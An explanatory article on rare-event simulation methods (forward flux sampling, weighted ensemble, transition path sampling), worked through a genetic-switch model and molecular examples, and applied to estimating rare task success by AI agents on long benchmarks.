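# Forward flux sampling, weighted ensemble and transition path sampling, and their use for estimating rare success by AI agents

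## Rare transitions and why direct simulation misses them

Forward flux sampling, weighted ensemble simulation and transition path sampling are computational methods for studying rare events, which are chance changes in a system that happen so seldom that an ordinary simulation usually ends before one occurs. Physicists and chemists developed these methods between 1996 and 2005, mainly to study molecules and living cells. They estimate how often an event happens and by what routes, without changing the rules that govern how the system moves. More recently, researchers have tried two of them on language models. People who test AI agents have the same difficulty observing a success when an agent almost never finishes a long task.

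A rare transition is usually described as a crossing between two states, A and B. For example, a liquid cooled below its freezing point (state A) can fluctuate for a long time before a chance fluctuation builds a crystal seed large enough to keep growing, and the liquid becomes solid (state B). The crossing is quick, and the system spends nearly all its time waiting in A. *Forward Flux Sampling for rare event simulations* (Allen, Valeriani and ten Wolde, 2009) gives examples at many scales, from changes in the shape of a protein to earthquakes and failures of telecommunications networks.

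If a crossing is short compared with the wait before it, and the chance of crossing in the next instant does not depend on how long the system has already waited, the waiting time T has the probability density k·exp(−kT), with a mean of 1/k. The rate constant k is the chance of crossing per unit of time. For k = 10⁻⁶ per second, the mean wait is about 11.5 days, and the chance of seeing a crossing in any given hour is about 0.36%.

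An agent's attempt has no open-ended wait, because it ends in success or failure within a time or cost limit. The quantity to estimate is therefore p, the probability of success within one attempt, rather than a rate per second. Doubling the observation time doubles the chance of seeing a rare crossing in the liquid, but doubling an agent's time limit may not change p if the agent has already gone wrong or stopped. In the physical system, the rate constant equals the frequency of excursions out of A multiplied by the probability that an excursion reaches B before returning to A. An agent's attempt corresponds to a single excursion, so p corresponds to that probability, and the number of attempts is chosen by whoever runs the agent.

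### The cost of counting successes

The direct way to measure p is to make N independent runs, count the K that succeed, and take K/N. This estimator is unbiased: its average over many repetitions of the whole experiment equals p. Its variance is p(1−p)/N. Dividing by p² gives the relative variance, which measures the error against the size of the thing measured:

relative variance = (1−p)/(Np)

A typical error of 10% means a relative variance of 0.01, which takes 100 runs when p is one half and about 10⁸ runs when p is 10⁻⁶. For small p, the relative variance is approximately one over the expected number of successes, so an investigator needs roughly a hundred successes however rare they are.

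Suppose p is 10⁻⁶ and an experiment consists of only 100,000 runs. About nine in ten such experiments will have no successes and give an estimate of zero. The rest will have at least one success and give an estimate at least ten times too high. The estimates are correct on average, but any single one is far from p.

In chemistry, the obstacle is computing time. Minh and Sarupria (2026), in *Path Sampling for Rare Events Boosted by Machine Learning*, note that many reactions take far longer to occur than straightforward molecular dynamics, the step-by-step simulation of moving atoms, can cover. With agents, money is also an obstacle. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0*, ran 15 models on 77 long command-line tasks and estimated an average cost of $48 for each task a model attempted. At that price, 10⁸ runs of one model on one task would cost $4.8 billion.

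### A mountain pass in the dark

Bolhuis, Chandler and colleagues subtitled their 2002 review of transition path sampling "Throwing ropes over rough mountain passes, in the dark", and this image helps explain most of the vocabulary. A hiker wanders at random at night in valley A. Valley B lies beyond a ridge. Nobody knows where the pass is, and almost every climb ends back in A.

The hiker's trajectory, or path, is the full sequence of positions from start to finish. A progress coordinate is a number chosen to measure how far the hiker has got, such as the distance east of the starting camp. Physicists often call it an order parameter. An interface is one fixed value of that number, here a north–south line on the map, where the investigator stops, stores or counts trajectories. Forward flux sampling splits the small probability of a crossing into steps between successive lines.

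Distance east is only one possible measure of progress, and it may be a poor one. Of two hikers who have both walked three kilometres east, one may stand just below the pass and the other at the end of a blind canyon. The committor distinguishes them because it is the probability that a run continued from a given state reaches B before returning to A (or, for an agent, before the task ends in failure). One could measure it by releasing many hikers from the same spot and recording the fraction who reach B before A. The committor is 0 in A and 1 in B, and *Reaction Coordinates are Optimal Channels of Energy Flow* (2024) identifies the transition state with the value one half, where the hiker is equally likely to end up on either side. The success probability p of a bounded attempt is the committor of the state in which the attempt begins.

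A reaction coordinate is a description of progress that tracks the committor. It is usually unknown at the outset, and Minh and Sarupria stress that the efficiency of rare-event methods depends strongly on how closely the methods follow the reaction coordinate. Computing the committor directly takes a lot of computation because it requires hundreds of short trajectories from each of many starting points.

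*Identification of simple reaction coordinates from complex dynamics* (2016) rejects the committor as the perfect reaction coordinate, although it conjectures that the committor nearly coincides with the coordinate it prefers. *Computing committors via Mahalanobis diffusion maps with enhanced sampling data* (2022) accepts the committor as optimal but objects, on practical grounds, that it doesn't show how a transition happens. For example, a probability of 0.3 at some spot on the mountain doesn't show how hikers get across. This hardly matters for estimating p, but it matters a good deal for understanding how successes come about.

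The path ensemble is the set of all trajectories that reach B, each weighted by its probability under the unaltered dynamics. It describes the routes to B, which the committor leaves out. The probability of a path through states x₀, x₁, …, xₙ is the probability of starting at x₀ multiplied by the probability of each step. If 95% of crossings use a northern pass and 5% a southern one, the ensemble contains both in those proportions, whereas a record of one successful hiker would show only one pass. For a protein, the equivalent of the choice of pass is the order in which the parts of the structure form.

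### Detailed balance

Some methods avoid the long wait by starting near the pass. Whether that works depends on detailed balance, the property of equilibrium dynamics that every step occurs as often as its reverse. With π(x) for the long-run share of time spent in state x, the condition for every pair of states is

π(x) · p(x→y) = π(y) · p(y→x)

It can fail, for example, if the hiker walks between three huts on a circular trail and a steady wind makes nine in ten moves clockwise. Each hut still gets a third of the visits in the long run, but 30% of all moves go from the first hut to the second and only about 3% go from the second to the first. A film of the hiker would look wrong in reverse because most moves would go against the wind.

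For a physical system at a fixed temperature, detailed balance means that the stationary distribution π is known without any simulation. It is the Boltzmann distribution, in which the probability of a state falls exponentially with its energy. Detailed balance also makes the dynamics reversible in time. The older Bennett–Chandler methods use π to calculate how probable the system is at the top of the ridge relative to A, then release trajectories there and measure how many end in B. Transition path sampling, in its usual form, alters one point on a successful path and runs the dynamics forward and backward from it. It needs the probability of the path's first state to decide whether to keep the new path.

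Nonequilibrium systems, such as a living cell that constantly burns fuel, lack detailed balance. Their stationary distribution is usually unknown in advance, and the backward half of a path can't be generated by simply reversing the motion. Allen and colleagues therefore consider both approaches unsuitable for such systems, though they note a proposed nonequilibrium version of transition path sampling. Forward flux sampling needs neither the distribution nor the reversal, because it only runs the system forward.

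### Language models and agents as random processes

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one at random according to those probabilities, appends it, and repeats, so two runs from the same prompt usually diverge. If the state is the whole text so far, this is a random process of the kind described above, and the probability of a complete response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

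A language model only appends tokens, so the reverse of any step has probability zero and detailed balance fails. In other ways, a language model is easier to handle than a cell. The prompt fixes the first state, and anyone with access to the token probabilities can calculate the exact probability of any path.

An agent is such a model acting in an environment. *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (Huang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) represents a run in a computer terminal as a sequence a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂ and so on. In turn t, the model writes a batch of commands aₜ based on the instructions and the outputs it has seen. A program called a harness executes the batch and returns the output oₜ. The environment may add its own randomness.

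The agent sees only part of that environment. *OS-Marathon* (Wu, Ai and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of long clerical tasks, therefore treats each task as a partially observable Markov decision process. The desktop has a complete underlying state, the agent receives observations such as screenshots, and the reward is 1 only if the whole task is complete at the end. In one trial, several agents filled in an expense report in relay. One agent removed receipts that it wrongly believed to be incorrect and failed to restore them. The next agent, with no record of the mistake, uploaded a receipt and reported its part finished. The committor of a run thus depends on the machine's state as well as the agent's text, so an investigator who wants to continue a run several times from the same midpoint has to copy both.

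### No successes on a long task

*Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, November 2026) reports results for nine coding agents on 69 software tasks. Each task is a chain of 5 to 15 requests on one codebase, with two to four hours allowed per request. After the first request, each one starts from the code the agent left at the end of the previous one. In one chain, the agent starts with an interpreter for version 5.1 of the Lua programming language and updates it through to version 5.5. A run solves its task only if it passes every step. The models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, xAI's Grok 4.7, and three Chinese models, Qwen 3.8 Max, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and MiMo 2.6 Pro. Each model made four runs on every task.

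Claude Opus 5.5 did best, succeeding in 18.5% of its runs. Thirty-eight of the 69 tasks were not solved by any model. Grok 4.7 failed all 144 of its runs on the 36 optimisation and feature implementation tasks, which make up two of the four task families.

If Grok's average success probability on the 36 tasks were above about 2%, the chance of seeing 144 failures in 144 runs would be less than one in twenty. In general, N failures and no successes exclude, at that standard, probabilities above roughly 3/N. Each task had only four runs, though, and four failures exclude only probabilities above 53% by the same standard. An agent that succeeds a third of the time would still fail all four runs in one case out of five. The failures also set no lower limit on the success probability, and values of one in a thousand and one in a billion fit the record about equally well.

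A single success gives only a rough estimate of the success probability. When NIST, the US standards institute, evaluated the Chinese model Kimi K3, the model completed a simulated 32-step cyberattack in one of ten attempts. The 95% interval for its success probability runs from about 0.3% to 45%.

All these agents still made partial progress. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, reached step 11. On the coding benchmark, Grok 4.7 passed 13.9% of its steps and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 56.8%. Multiplying these rates across a task's steps underestimates how often the two agents solve the whole task. For a task of the median length, eight steps, this gives Grok about one chance in seven million, but it solved 1.4% of its runs. The same calculation gives Claude 1.1%, compared with an actual 18.5%.

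The multiplication fails because the steps are far from independent. Across all nine models, a step passed 70.2% of the time after a passed step, but only 14.1% of the time after a failed one. Some of that gap must come from good code making the next request easier, and some from certain tasks being easier throughout. Starting each step from a reference solution would separate the two effects, but Zeng and colleagues leave that experiment to future work.

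Testing subtasks separately can err in the opposite direction, by overestimating success. In *HandsOffBench* (Chua, 1 December 2026), no agent configuration completed any of 32 everyday projects, although the strongest model fully completed 31.5% of the subtasks, or 38.5% with a more elaborate harness. Agents did substantially worse on the same subtasks inside a project than in isolation, so multiplying the isolated pass rates would start from numbers that are too high.

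Similar scores for partial progress don't imply similar chances of finishing either. In OS-Marathon, an agent built on GPT-5 filled in 33.5% of individual fields correctly and one built on Claude Opus 4.5 filled in 31.9%, but the first completed 2.78% of whole tasks and the second 0.56%. Agents can also lose progress. Li and colleagues scored runs every 30 minutes and found 65 whose final score was clearly below an earlier one, often because the agent had damaged its own work.

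A count of zero, one or two successes puts an upper bound on p, but zero successes give no lower bound above zero. Partial progress could narrow the estimate if the evaluator knew the committor, which is the probability of finishing from each point the runs reached. The share of steps passed and the average reward are only progress coordinates chosen by benchmark designers, and how well they track the committor has to be determined for each task.

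## How forward flux sampling measures the flipping of a genetic switch

Forward flux sampling can use partial progress even when the committor is unknown. It saves the states of trajectories that have got part of the way from A to B, runs many new trajectories from those states, and multiplies together the fractions that get further. Allen, Warren and ten Wolde introduced the method in *Sampling rare switching events in biochemical networks*, using a small model of a genetic switch. Direct simulation of the model is slow because the switch rarely flips, but it is still feasible as a check on the answer.

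A genetic switch is a group of genes with two stable patterns of activity. A well-known example controls whether bacteriophage lambda, a virus that infects the bacterium *E. coli*, lies dormant in the bacterium's DNA or multiplies and kills its host. In their 2009 review, Allen and colleagues put the rate of spontaneous flips at less than one in a billion bacterial generations.

### Two genes that repress each other

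In the model, gene A makes protein A and gene B makes protein B. Two molecules of the same protein can pair up, and a pair can attach to a control site on the DNA between the genes. A pair of A molecules on the site stops production of B, and a pair of B molecules stops production of A. If A is plentiful, A pairs occupy the site most of the time, so gene B makes little protein and A stays plentiful. The state in which B is plentiful is stable for the same reason.

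The model has two versions. In the exclusive switch, the site holds only one pair at a time. In the general switch, an A pair and a B pair can both be attached at once, and then neither gene makes protein.

The unit of time is the average time an active gene takes to make one protein molecule. Each molecule disappears at a rate of 0.25 per unit of time, which represents breakdown and dilution as the cell grows. Pairs form and split at a rate of 5, attach to the site at a rate of 5 and fall off at a rate of 1. The standard Gillespie algorithm uses these rates to generate a random trajectory. At each step it draws one random number to set the time of the next reaction and another to choose the reaction. Production and disappearance have no reverse reactions in the model, so the switch lacks detailed balance.

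The progress coordinate is the difference between the total numbers of the two proteins, including molecules that are paired or bound to the DNA. The original paper uses N_B − N_A, which rises as the switch flips from the A-rich state to the B-rich state, and the 2009 review uses N_A − N_B. With N_B − N_A, the switch is in state A when the coordinate is at or below about −24 and in state B when it reaches about 24.

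In a direct simulation lasting 9 billion units of time, the exclusive switch flipped 8,808 times. The fitted rate constant was (9.4 ± 0.2) × 10⁻⁷, or about one flip per million units of time.

### From one interface to the next

In *Simulating rare events in equilibrium or non-equilibrium stochastic systems*, Allen, Frenkel and ten Wolde give the settings and measured probabilities for the exclusive switch, so readers can follow a calculation from start to finish. They place interfaces at −24, −22, −18, −15, −12, −9, −4 and 24. The procedure, now called direct forward flux sampling, works as follows.

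1. Simulate the switch in state A. Each time it leaves A and crosses −24, count the crossing and save the complete state: the number of every kind of molecule and whatever is attached to the DNA. Continue until there are 1,000 saved states. The number of crossings divided by the elapsed time is the flux out of A. If the switch happens to reach B, put it back in A and let it settle before going on.
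2. Pick one of the saved states at random and run the simulation forward from it with fresh random numbers. Stop when the switch either reaches −22, which counts as a success, or returns to A, which counts as a failure. Save the final state of every success. Do this 6,000 times and record the share of successes.
3. Repeat the step from the states saved at −22, aiming for −18, and then from each later interface in turn until trials reach B.

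| Stage | Trials | Share that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| −24 to −22 | 6,000 | 0.25 |
| −22 to −18 | 5,000 | 0.20 |
| −18 to −15 | 4,000 | 0.30 |
| −15 to −12 | 4,000 | 0.26 |
| −12 to −9 | 5,000 | 0.24 |
| −9 to −4 | 5,000 | 0.24 |
| −4 to 24 | 4,000 | 0.34 |

The shares in the table are averages over many repetitions. Their product is about 7.6 × 10⁻⁵, and Allen and colleagues report (7.8 ± 0.1) × 10⁻⁵ from the unrounded values. The flux is 0.0122, or one departure from A every 82 units of time. Multiplying the flux by this product gives a rate constant of (9.4 ± 0.2) × 10⁻⁷, the same as in the direct simulation. The calculation took about 1.1 × 10¹¹ simulation steps, compared with 14.8 × 10¹¹ for the direct run.

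A third of the trials in the last stage succeed, even though that stage covers more than half the distance. A switch that has reached −4 still has more A than B, but it has already completed the difficult part of the crossing.

The method never applies a force to push the switch towards B. It is efficient because it keeps the lucky fluctuations that a direct simulation would lose when the system slid back to A. The dynamics must be random, because otherwise every trial from a given state would be identical. Ordinary molecular dynamics is deterministic, so researchers add weak random noise. Similarly, the method works with a language model if tokens are drawn at random, but not if the model always takes the most probable token and the environment is also deterministic.

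The trials can also be joined into complete transition paths. If the investigator records which saved state each successful trial started from, they can trace the trials that reached B back to their starting states at −4, then to the trials that produced those states, and so on back to A. The paths branch like a tree, with many sharing their early parts and differing later. Allen and colleagues prove that these paths appear in the same proportions as in an infinitely long direct simulation. However, the sample is coarser near A, where there are fewer distinct segments.

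Each stage picks its starting states at random, so some of the original crossings leave no descendants by chance. If the investigator saves too few states, all the paths that reach B can descend from a single original crossing. When the number of saved states is close to the number of interfaces, nearly all of those paths may descend from a handful of crossings.

### Why the product needs no loss of memory

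The formula behind the calculation is

k_AB = Φ × P(1|0) × P(2|1) × … × P(n|n−1)

Here Φ is the flux out of A through the first interface, numbered 0, and interface n is the boundary of B. P(i+1|i) is the probability that a trajectory from A that has just reached interface i for the first time will reach interface i+1 before returning to A. For an agent's single attempt, the product of these probabilities, without Φ, is the success probability p, and a trial fails when the attempt ends without success.

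Multiplying the probabilities may look like an assumption that the system forgets its past at each interface. It would be one if the trials started from some standard set of states, but they start from the states that real trajectories from A have reached. An example with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose that half the states saved at one interface have an A pair on the DNA and half have a B pair. Of the trials from the A-pair states, 10% reach the next interface, and 10% of those continue to B. From the B-pair states, 30% reach the next interface, and 50% of those continue to B. The overall probability of reaching B is

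0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.08

In forward flux sampling, 20% of trials succeed in the first stage. Three quarters of the newly saved states descend from B-pair states, so 40% of trials succeed in the second stage, and the estimate is again 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. Starting the second stage from an equal mixture would give a success rate of 30% and an estimate of 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. *Computing stationary distributions in equilibrium and non-equilibrium systems with Forward Flux Sampling* (Valeriani, Allen and colleagues, 2007) draws this contrast with milestoning, another interface method, which assumes that the chance of crossing doesn't depend on the path's full history.

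The product is correct only if every successful path crosses every interface in order. If some paths could reach B by going around interface 3, the trials would never count them and the estimate would be too low. The genetic switch meets this condition because producing or losing one molecule changes the coordinate by one and the other reactions leave it unchanged, so the switch can't jump over an interface. A path may still turn back and cross the same interface many times, because only its first arrival counts.

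### Growing one path at a time

Direct forward flux sampling advances a collection of states together. Two variants start from a single crossing of the first interface and finish with it before moving to another crossing.

Branched growth starts a fixed number of trials from that crossing, then a fixed number from each success, and so on. The number of branches that reach B, divided by the largest number that could have, estimates the probability of reaching B. The investigator averages this estimate over many trees, counting those that die out as zeros. For the exclusive switch, Allen and colleagues used between four and six trials per state. If every trial had succeeded, 48,000 branches would have reached B, but at the measured probability fewer than four do on average. Slightly more trials per state make the tree grow explosively, and slightly fewer make it die early, so the variant is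 efficient only within a narrow range of settings.

The Rosenbluth-like variant is named after a method for simulating polymer chains. It also fires several trials at each interface, but continues from only one randomly chosen success. This gives unbranched paths that are easy to study and requires little storage. Each path is weighted by the product of the numbers of successes along the way, because otherwise a path through promising states would count no more than one that barely got through. For example, a path with three, three and two successes at its interfaces has a weight of 18, and one with two, one and one has a weight of 2.

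Both variants gave the same flipping rate as direct forward flux sampling, within error. The basic idea is older than all three methods. Telecommunications engineers already had a similar method called RESTART, and weighted ensemble simulation, also earlier, splits trajectories that carry shares of the total probability.

### The error of a product

Let pᵢ be the true probability of success in stage i, qᵢ = 1 − pᵢ the probability of failure, and Mᵢ the number of trials. The number of successes is binomial, with mean Mᵢpᵢ and variance Mᵢpᵢqᵢ. Dividing the number of successes by Mᵢ gives an estimate of pᵢ with variance pᵢqᵢ/Mᵢ. Its relative variance is qᵢ/(pᵢMᵢ), the same expression as for counting successes directly, but here pᵢ is not small.

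To combine the stages, write each estimate as pᵢ(1 + eᵢ), where eᵢ is its relative error. The product of the estimates equals the true product times (1 + e₀)(1 + e₁)(1 + e₂)…, which is close to 1 + e₀ + e₁ + e₂ + … when the errors are small. If the errors are uncorrelated, their variances add:

relative variance ≈ Σ qᵢ/(pᵢMᵢ)

Allen, Frenkel and ten Wolde derived this formula in *Forward Flux Sampling-type schemes for simulating rare events*. For example, a success probability of 10⁻⁶ can be split into six stages, each with p = 0.1 and 1,000 trials. Each stage contributes 0.9/(0.1 × 1,000) = 0.009, so the sum is 0.054, and its square root is a relative standard error of about 23%. Counting successes directly would need about 18.5 million runs for the same accuracy, while the staged method uses 6,000 trials.

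The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a trial and a direct run take different amounts of computing. A trial from a late interface starts well along the path, but if it fails it usually has to run all the way back to A. The advantage of forward flux sampling still grows quickly as the event becomes rarer. For a probability of 10⁻¹², twelve stages with 2,000 trials each would give the same 23% error. That is 24,000 trials, four times as many as before, whereas direct simulation would need a million times as many runs.

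The formula rests on four assumptions:

- All the states saved at one interface have the same chance of success.
- Good or bad luck at one interface has no bearing on the next.
- Every stage produces at least one success.
- The flux out of A has no error.

The last assumption is easy to relax by adding 1/N₀ to the sum, where N₀ is the number of crossings counted at the first interface. *Nonadiabatic forward flux sampling for excited-state rare events* (Reiner, Bachmair and colleagues, 2022) does this in adapting the method to molecules that have absorbed light. An agent's attempt has no flux, so it doesn't need this term.

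Differences in the saved states' chances of success matter more. Allen and colleagues call the variance of these chances at an interface the landscape variance, Uᵢ. It adds roughly Uᵢ/(pᵢ²Nᵢ) to the relative variance, where Nᵢ is the number of saved states. Running more trials from the same states doesn't reduce this term. In the six-stage example, each stage passes about 100 states to the next. Suppose that at each of the five later interfaces, one state in ten always succeeds and the others always fail. The average chance is still 0.1, but Uᵢ is 0.09, and each of these stages adds 0.09 to the relative variance. The typical error rises from 23% to more than 70%.

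Allen and colleagues tested the formulas on a simple problem, a particle moving at random between two stable points in a two-dimensional force field without detailed balance. The predicted amount of computation and the predicted variance were very close to the measured values. For the genetic switch, and for a model of a polymer passing through a pore, both predictions could be off by a factor of about ten. So could the predicted efficiency, which is one divided by the product of the amount of computation and the variance. Correlations between successive interfaces are a likely cause.

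For the exclusive switch settings in the table, the formula gives a relative standard error of 6.6% for one pass through the seven stages. If the true variance were ten times as large, the error would be 21%. Repeating the whole calculation several times gives a safer error estimate, because the spread of the results includes the effects of unequal states and correlated stages, although it can't reveal a route that every repetition missed.

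If interfaces are too far apart, almost no trials succeed, and if they are too close together, the states collected are nearly identical and add little information. For a fixed number of interfaces and equal numbers of trials, the error is smallest when every stage has the same probability of success, so interfaces should be closer together where progress is hard. Kratzer, Arnold and Allen (2013), in *Automatic, optimized interface placement in forward flux sampling simulations*, recommend a probability above about 0.3 and find that efficiency drops sharply below 0.2. One of their two automatic methods runs a few exploratory trials from the current interface, records how far each one gets, and places the next interface where the desired share would reach it. They tested it on the crystallisation of 4,096 charged particles. With 100 evenly spaced interfaces, no trial had got past the early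 ones, so they used what they had learned to place 36 interfaces by hand and compared the automatic methods with those. Automatic placement raised the estimated efficiency about a hundredfold, though the rate constant was still uncertain by a factor of about ten. They also warn that moving an interface closer whenever a stage has no successes biases the rate upwards, because only the unlucky stages are retried. Repeating the whole run with the final positions avoids this bias.

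### Why the exclusive switch is more stable

The general switch flips about 45 times as often as the exclusive switch, with a rate constant of 4.2 × 10⁻⁵ compared with 9.4 × 10⁻⁷. The two leave state A almost equally often, with fluxes of 0.0133 and 0.0121 when the boundary of B is at 25. But an excursion from A is much more likely to reach B in the general switch, with a probability of 0.0031 compared with 0.000078 in the exclusive one.

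Allen and colleagues also varied the boundaries of the two states. For the exclusive switch, this changed the flux about tenfold, but the probability of reaching B changed by nearly the same factor in the opposite direction, so the rate constant stayed between 9.5 and 9.6 × 10⁻⁷. Compared with direct simulation, forward flux sampling used 3 to 6 times less computing time for the general switch and 40 to 90 times less for the exclusive one. They then made proteins disappear more slowly, which made the exclusive switch 500 times more stable, and obtained a rate constant of (1.92 ± 0.09) × 10⁻⁹. A direct simulation would have had to run 500 times as long to produce as many flips as before.

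The transition paths explain the difference. In the general switch, a chance fluctuation produces a pair of B molecules, which can immediately attach to the DNA beside the A pair already there. Both genes are then off. The A molecules gradually disappear, and the switch passes through a stage with very few molecules of either protein. If the A pair falls off first, gene B becomes active and the switch flips. In the exclusive switch, the new B pair can't attach until the A pair falls off. Flipping therefore takes two unlikely events close together in time, and the stage with almost no protein doesn't occur.

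To measure the committor, Allen and colleagues started 100 test trajectories from each of many states along these paths. With an A pair on the DNA, the switch needed a larger surplus of free B molecules to have the same chance of flipping as with a B pair. The difference in protein numbers is therefore not a full reaction coordinate. The rate was still correct because the saved states include what is on the DNA, which the coordinate ignores. However, a coordinate that leaves out something important can produce wrong rates when the sample of paths is small.

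The paths from A to B also differ from the time-reversed paths from B to A, even though the model treats the two proteins identically, because the system lacks detailed balance. The states a switch passes through while flipping are therefore not a typical sample of the states with the same protein difference, so a method that started its trials from the stationary distribution would use the wrong mixture of states.

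The two-gene model is far simpler than the real virus. A 2009 review by Allen and colleagues describes a later simulation of the bacteriophage lambda switch with more than 500 reactions. The simulation used the same progress coordinate and reproduced the extreme stability seen in experiments. A DNA loop, which the two-gene model leaves out, was important for that stability.

### Crystals and bubbles

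The same procedure works for any system with random dynamics. *Studying Rare Events using Forward-Flux Sampling* (2019) covers its uses, from molecules to the reversal of magnetic domains. Nucleation, the formation of the first seed of a new phase, is a useful test because equilibrium methods can also calculate its rate.

Allen and colleagues review a study of molten sodium chloride crystallising at a temperature moderately below its freezing point, with the size of the largest solid cluster as the progress coordinate. The researchers calculated the crystallisation rate with forward flux sampling and with a Bennett–Chandler method, and the results agreed within their statistical errors. For the Bennett–Chandler calculation, they found the height of the barrier with umbrella sampling, which confines separate simulations to successive ranges of cluster size and combines them to find how improbable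 each size is. Because the two methods calculate the rate so differently, their agreement is good evidence for both results.

Earlier umbrella sampling had suggested that the first bubbles in an overheated liquid are branched and irregular, whereas forward flux sampling produced compact ones, which tended to appear where the liquid was briefly hotter than average. Allen and colleagues attribute the difference to the assumption in umbrella sampling that the liquid is in local thermal equilibrium at every stage of bubble growth. Under that assumption, umbrella sampling weights each shape by its equilibrium probability, even if a growing bubble rarely has time to form it. Forward flux sampling follows the actual dynamics, so it could have produced branched bubbles, but those routes were too slow to matter. Similarly, in simulations of oppositely charged particles, the growing crystal did not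 follow the path of lowest free energy under some conditions.

Equilibrium methods offer no such comparison when an outside force keeps the system moving. Allen and colleagues studied a simplified magnet on a grid whose rows slide past one another, like layers of a stirred liquid. Clusters of the new phase formed fastest at an intermediate sliding speed. Neither the rates nor a simple comparison of states with a committor of one half explained this peak, so the researchers had to change the model's rules. When the rows slid in random directions, so that the motion no longer pulled clusters apart, the decline at high speeds disappeared. A closer analysis of the states with a committor of one half showed that moderate sliding helps by bringing clusters together.

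## How weighted ensemble simulation obtains molecular rates

Weighted ensemble simulation runs many trajectories in parallel and pauses them all at regular times to copy some and remove others, whereas forward flux sampling follows each trial until it reaches the next interface or returns to A. Huber and Kim introduced weighted ensemble simulation in *Weighted-Ensemble Brownian Dynamics Simulations for Protein Association Reactions* (1996) to study how two proteins bind in solution. Binding is hard to simulate directly because most pairs drift apart.

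*Weighted ensemble* (Aristoff, Copperman and colleagues, 2022) traces the idea of splitting and merging trajectories to a 1950s algorithm attributed to John von Neumann, which can become unstable in long runs. Huber and Kim changed the algorithm by sorting the trajectories into bins and splitting and merging only within each bin. Splitting and merging at each pause then leaves the total probability in each bin unchanged, so estimates from long runs converge.

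### Splitting and merging walkers

A walker is one of the parallel trajectories together with its weight, its share of the total probability. The investigator divides the progress coordinate into bins and chooses a target number of walkers per bin and a time interval τ. The procedure is as follows.

1. Start the walkers in A with equal weights that add up to one.
2. Run each walker independently for a time τ under the system's ordinary dynamics.
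3. Sort the walkers into bins.
4. If a bin holds too few walkers, split some of them: replace a walker with identical copies that share its weight equally. If a bin holds too many, merge some: take two walkers, remove one at random, and give the survivor both weights. A walker's chance of surviving is proportional to its weight. Empty bins stay empty.
5. Return to step 2.

Step 4 is called resampling. The copies of a walker start from the same state but use different random numbers, so they soon diverge.

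Suppose there are two bins, one near A and one farther away, with a target of two walkers in each. After the first run, the near bin has three walkers and the far bin has one, and each walker has a weight of 1/4.

| Moment | Weights in the near bin | Weights in the far bin | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first run | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 1/4 | 1 |
| After resampling | 1/2, 1/4 | 1/8, 1/8 | 1 |
| After the second run | 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 | 1/8 | 1 |
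| After resampling | 1/2, 3/8 | 1/16, 1/16 | 1 |

During the second run, one of the two walkers in the far bin moves back to the near bin. The near bin then has three walkers, and the two lightest merge into one with a weight of 3/8. At the end, the far bin gets half of the computing effort, although it holds only an eighth of the probability. With many bins in a row, walkers with weights of a billionth or less can reach B.

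The rule for choosing the survivor keeps the average correct. Let q₁ be the probability that the walker with weight 1/4 goes on to reach B, and q₂ the same probability for the walker with weight 1/8. Before the merger, the two contribute q₁/4 + q₂/8 to the expected weight arriving in B. The heavier walker survives with probability 2/3 and the lighter one with probability 1/3, so the expected contribution afterwards is

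(2/3)(3/8)q₁ + (1/3)(3/8)q₂ = q₁/4 + q₂/8

Always keeping the more advanced walker would break this equality. *Lessons Learned from a Ligand-Unbinding Stress Test for Weighted Ensemble Simulations* (Bogetti, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes an early version of the team's software that used a progress score to choose which walkers survived. Light walkers near the front took on heavy weights, and two heavy walkers went straight from the initial state to the target as if there were no barrier.

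### Why any choice of bins gives the right average

Zhang, Jasnow and Zuckerman (2008), in *The "weighted ensemble" path sampling method is statistically exact*, treat the method as resampling whole trajectories. At any pause, the weighted walkers are a sample from the distribution of paths up to that time. Splitting and merging replace this sample with another that has the same averages. Each path's next steps depend only on the path so far, and a copy has the same past as the original, so the sample is still correct at the next pause and, by the same argument, at every later one.

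This argument does not depend on the bins, which only determine which walkers to copy or remove. An investigator can therefore place them anywhere and move them during a run. The argument also holds when the dynamics depend on the whole history of a path. As a test, Zhang and colleagues simulated a random walk that avoids the grid sites it has visited most often. In direct simulation, 10.854% of walks reached the right-hand wall before the left-hand one. Weighted ensemble simulation gave 10.865%, with an uncertainty of 0.015 percentage points. In another test, they simulated a particle crossing a barrier and changed the number of bins at random before every resampling. They still obtained the correct distribution of crossing times.

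Aristoff (2016), in *Analysis and Optimization of Weighted Ensemble Sampling*, proves a more general version without bins. Each copy gets the parent's weight divided by the expected number of copies. For example, if a walker with weight 0.1 has an even chance of one copy or none, the copy gets a weight of 0.2, and the average weight over the two outcomes is still 0.1. The only restriction on copying is that every walker must have some chance of surviving.

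The proof multiplies each walker's weight by the expected final result from its present state, then sums over all walkers. Neither resampling nor running the dynamics changes the expected value of this sum. At the start, the sum equals the true answer on average, so the final estimate does too. This looser rule keeps the total weight at one only on average, whereas splitting and merging within bins keeps it at exactly one.

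Aristoff also splits the variance of the estimate into a part from the random dynamics between pauses and a part from resampling, as does *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026). The proof that the estimate is unbiased does not limit either part, so the method can be right on average even if most runs end with no walker in B and give an estimate of zero. As in forward flux sampling, all the arrivals in B may also descend from a single early success.

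Bogetti and colleagues tested the method on the release of ADP, a small charged molecule, from Eg5, a protein that helps cells divide. This release takes seconds in reality. They tried 44 protocols with a combined 43.8 microseconds of simulation. Their best version with bins produced its first release after 4.7 microseconds of simulation, and a version without bins did so after 2.0. They still could not estimate a rate constant, because repeatedly splitting the same leading walkers had left those walkers with extremely small weights, while a few others held most of the probability.

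### Reading a rate from the flow into B

For an attempt with a fixed end, such as an agent's run on a task, weighted ensemble simulation estimates the success probability p by adding up the weights of all walkers that reach B before the end. Estimating a molecular rate constant takes an extra step, because the wait for a crossing has no fixed end and is far longer than any walker can run.

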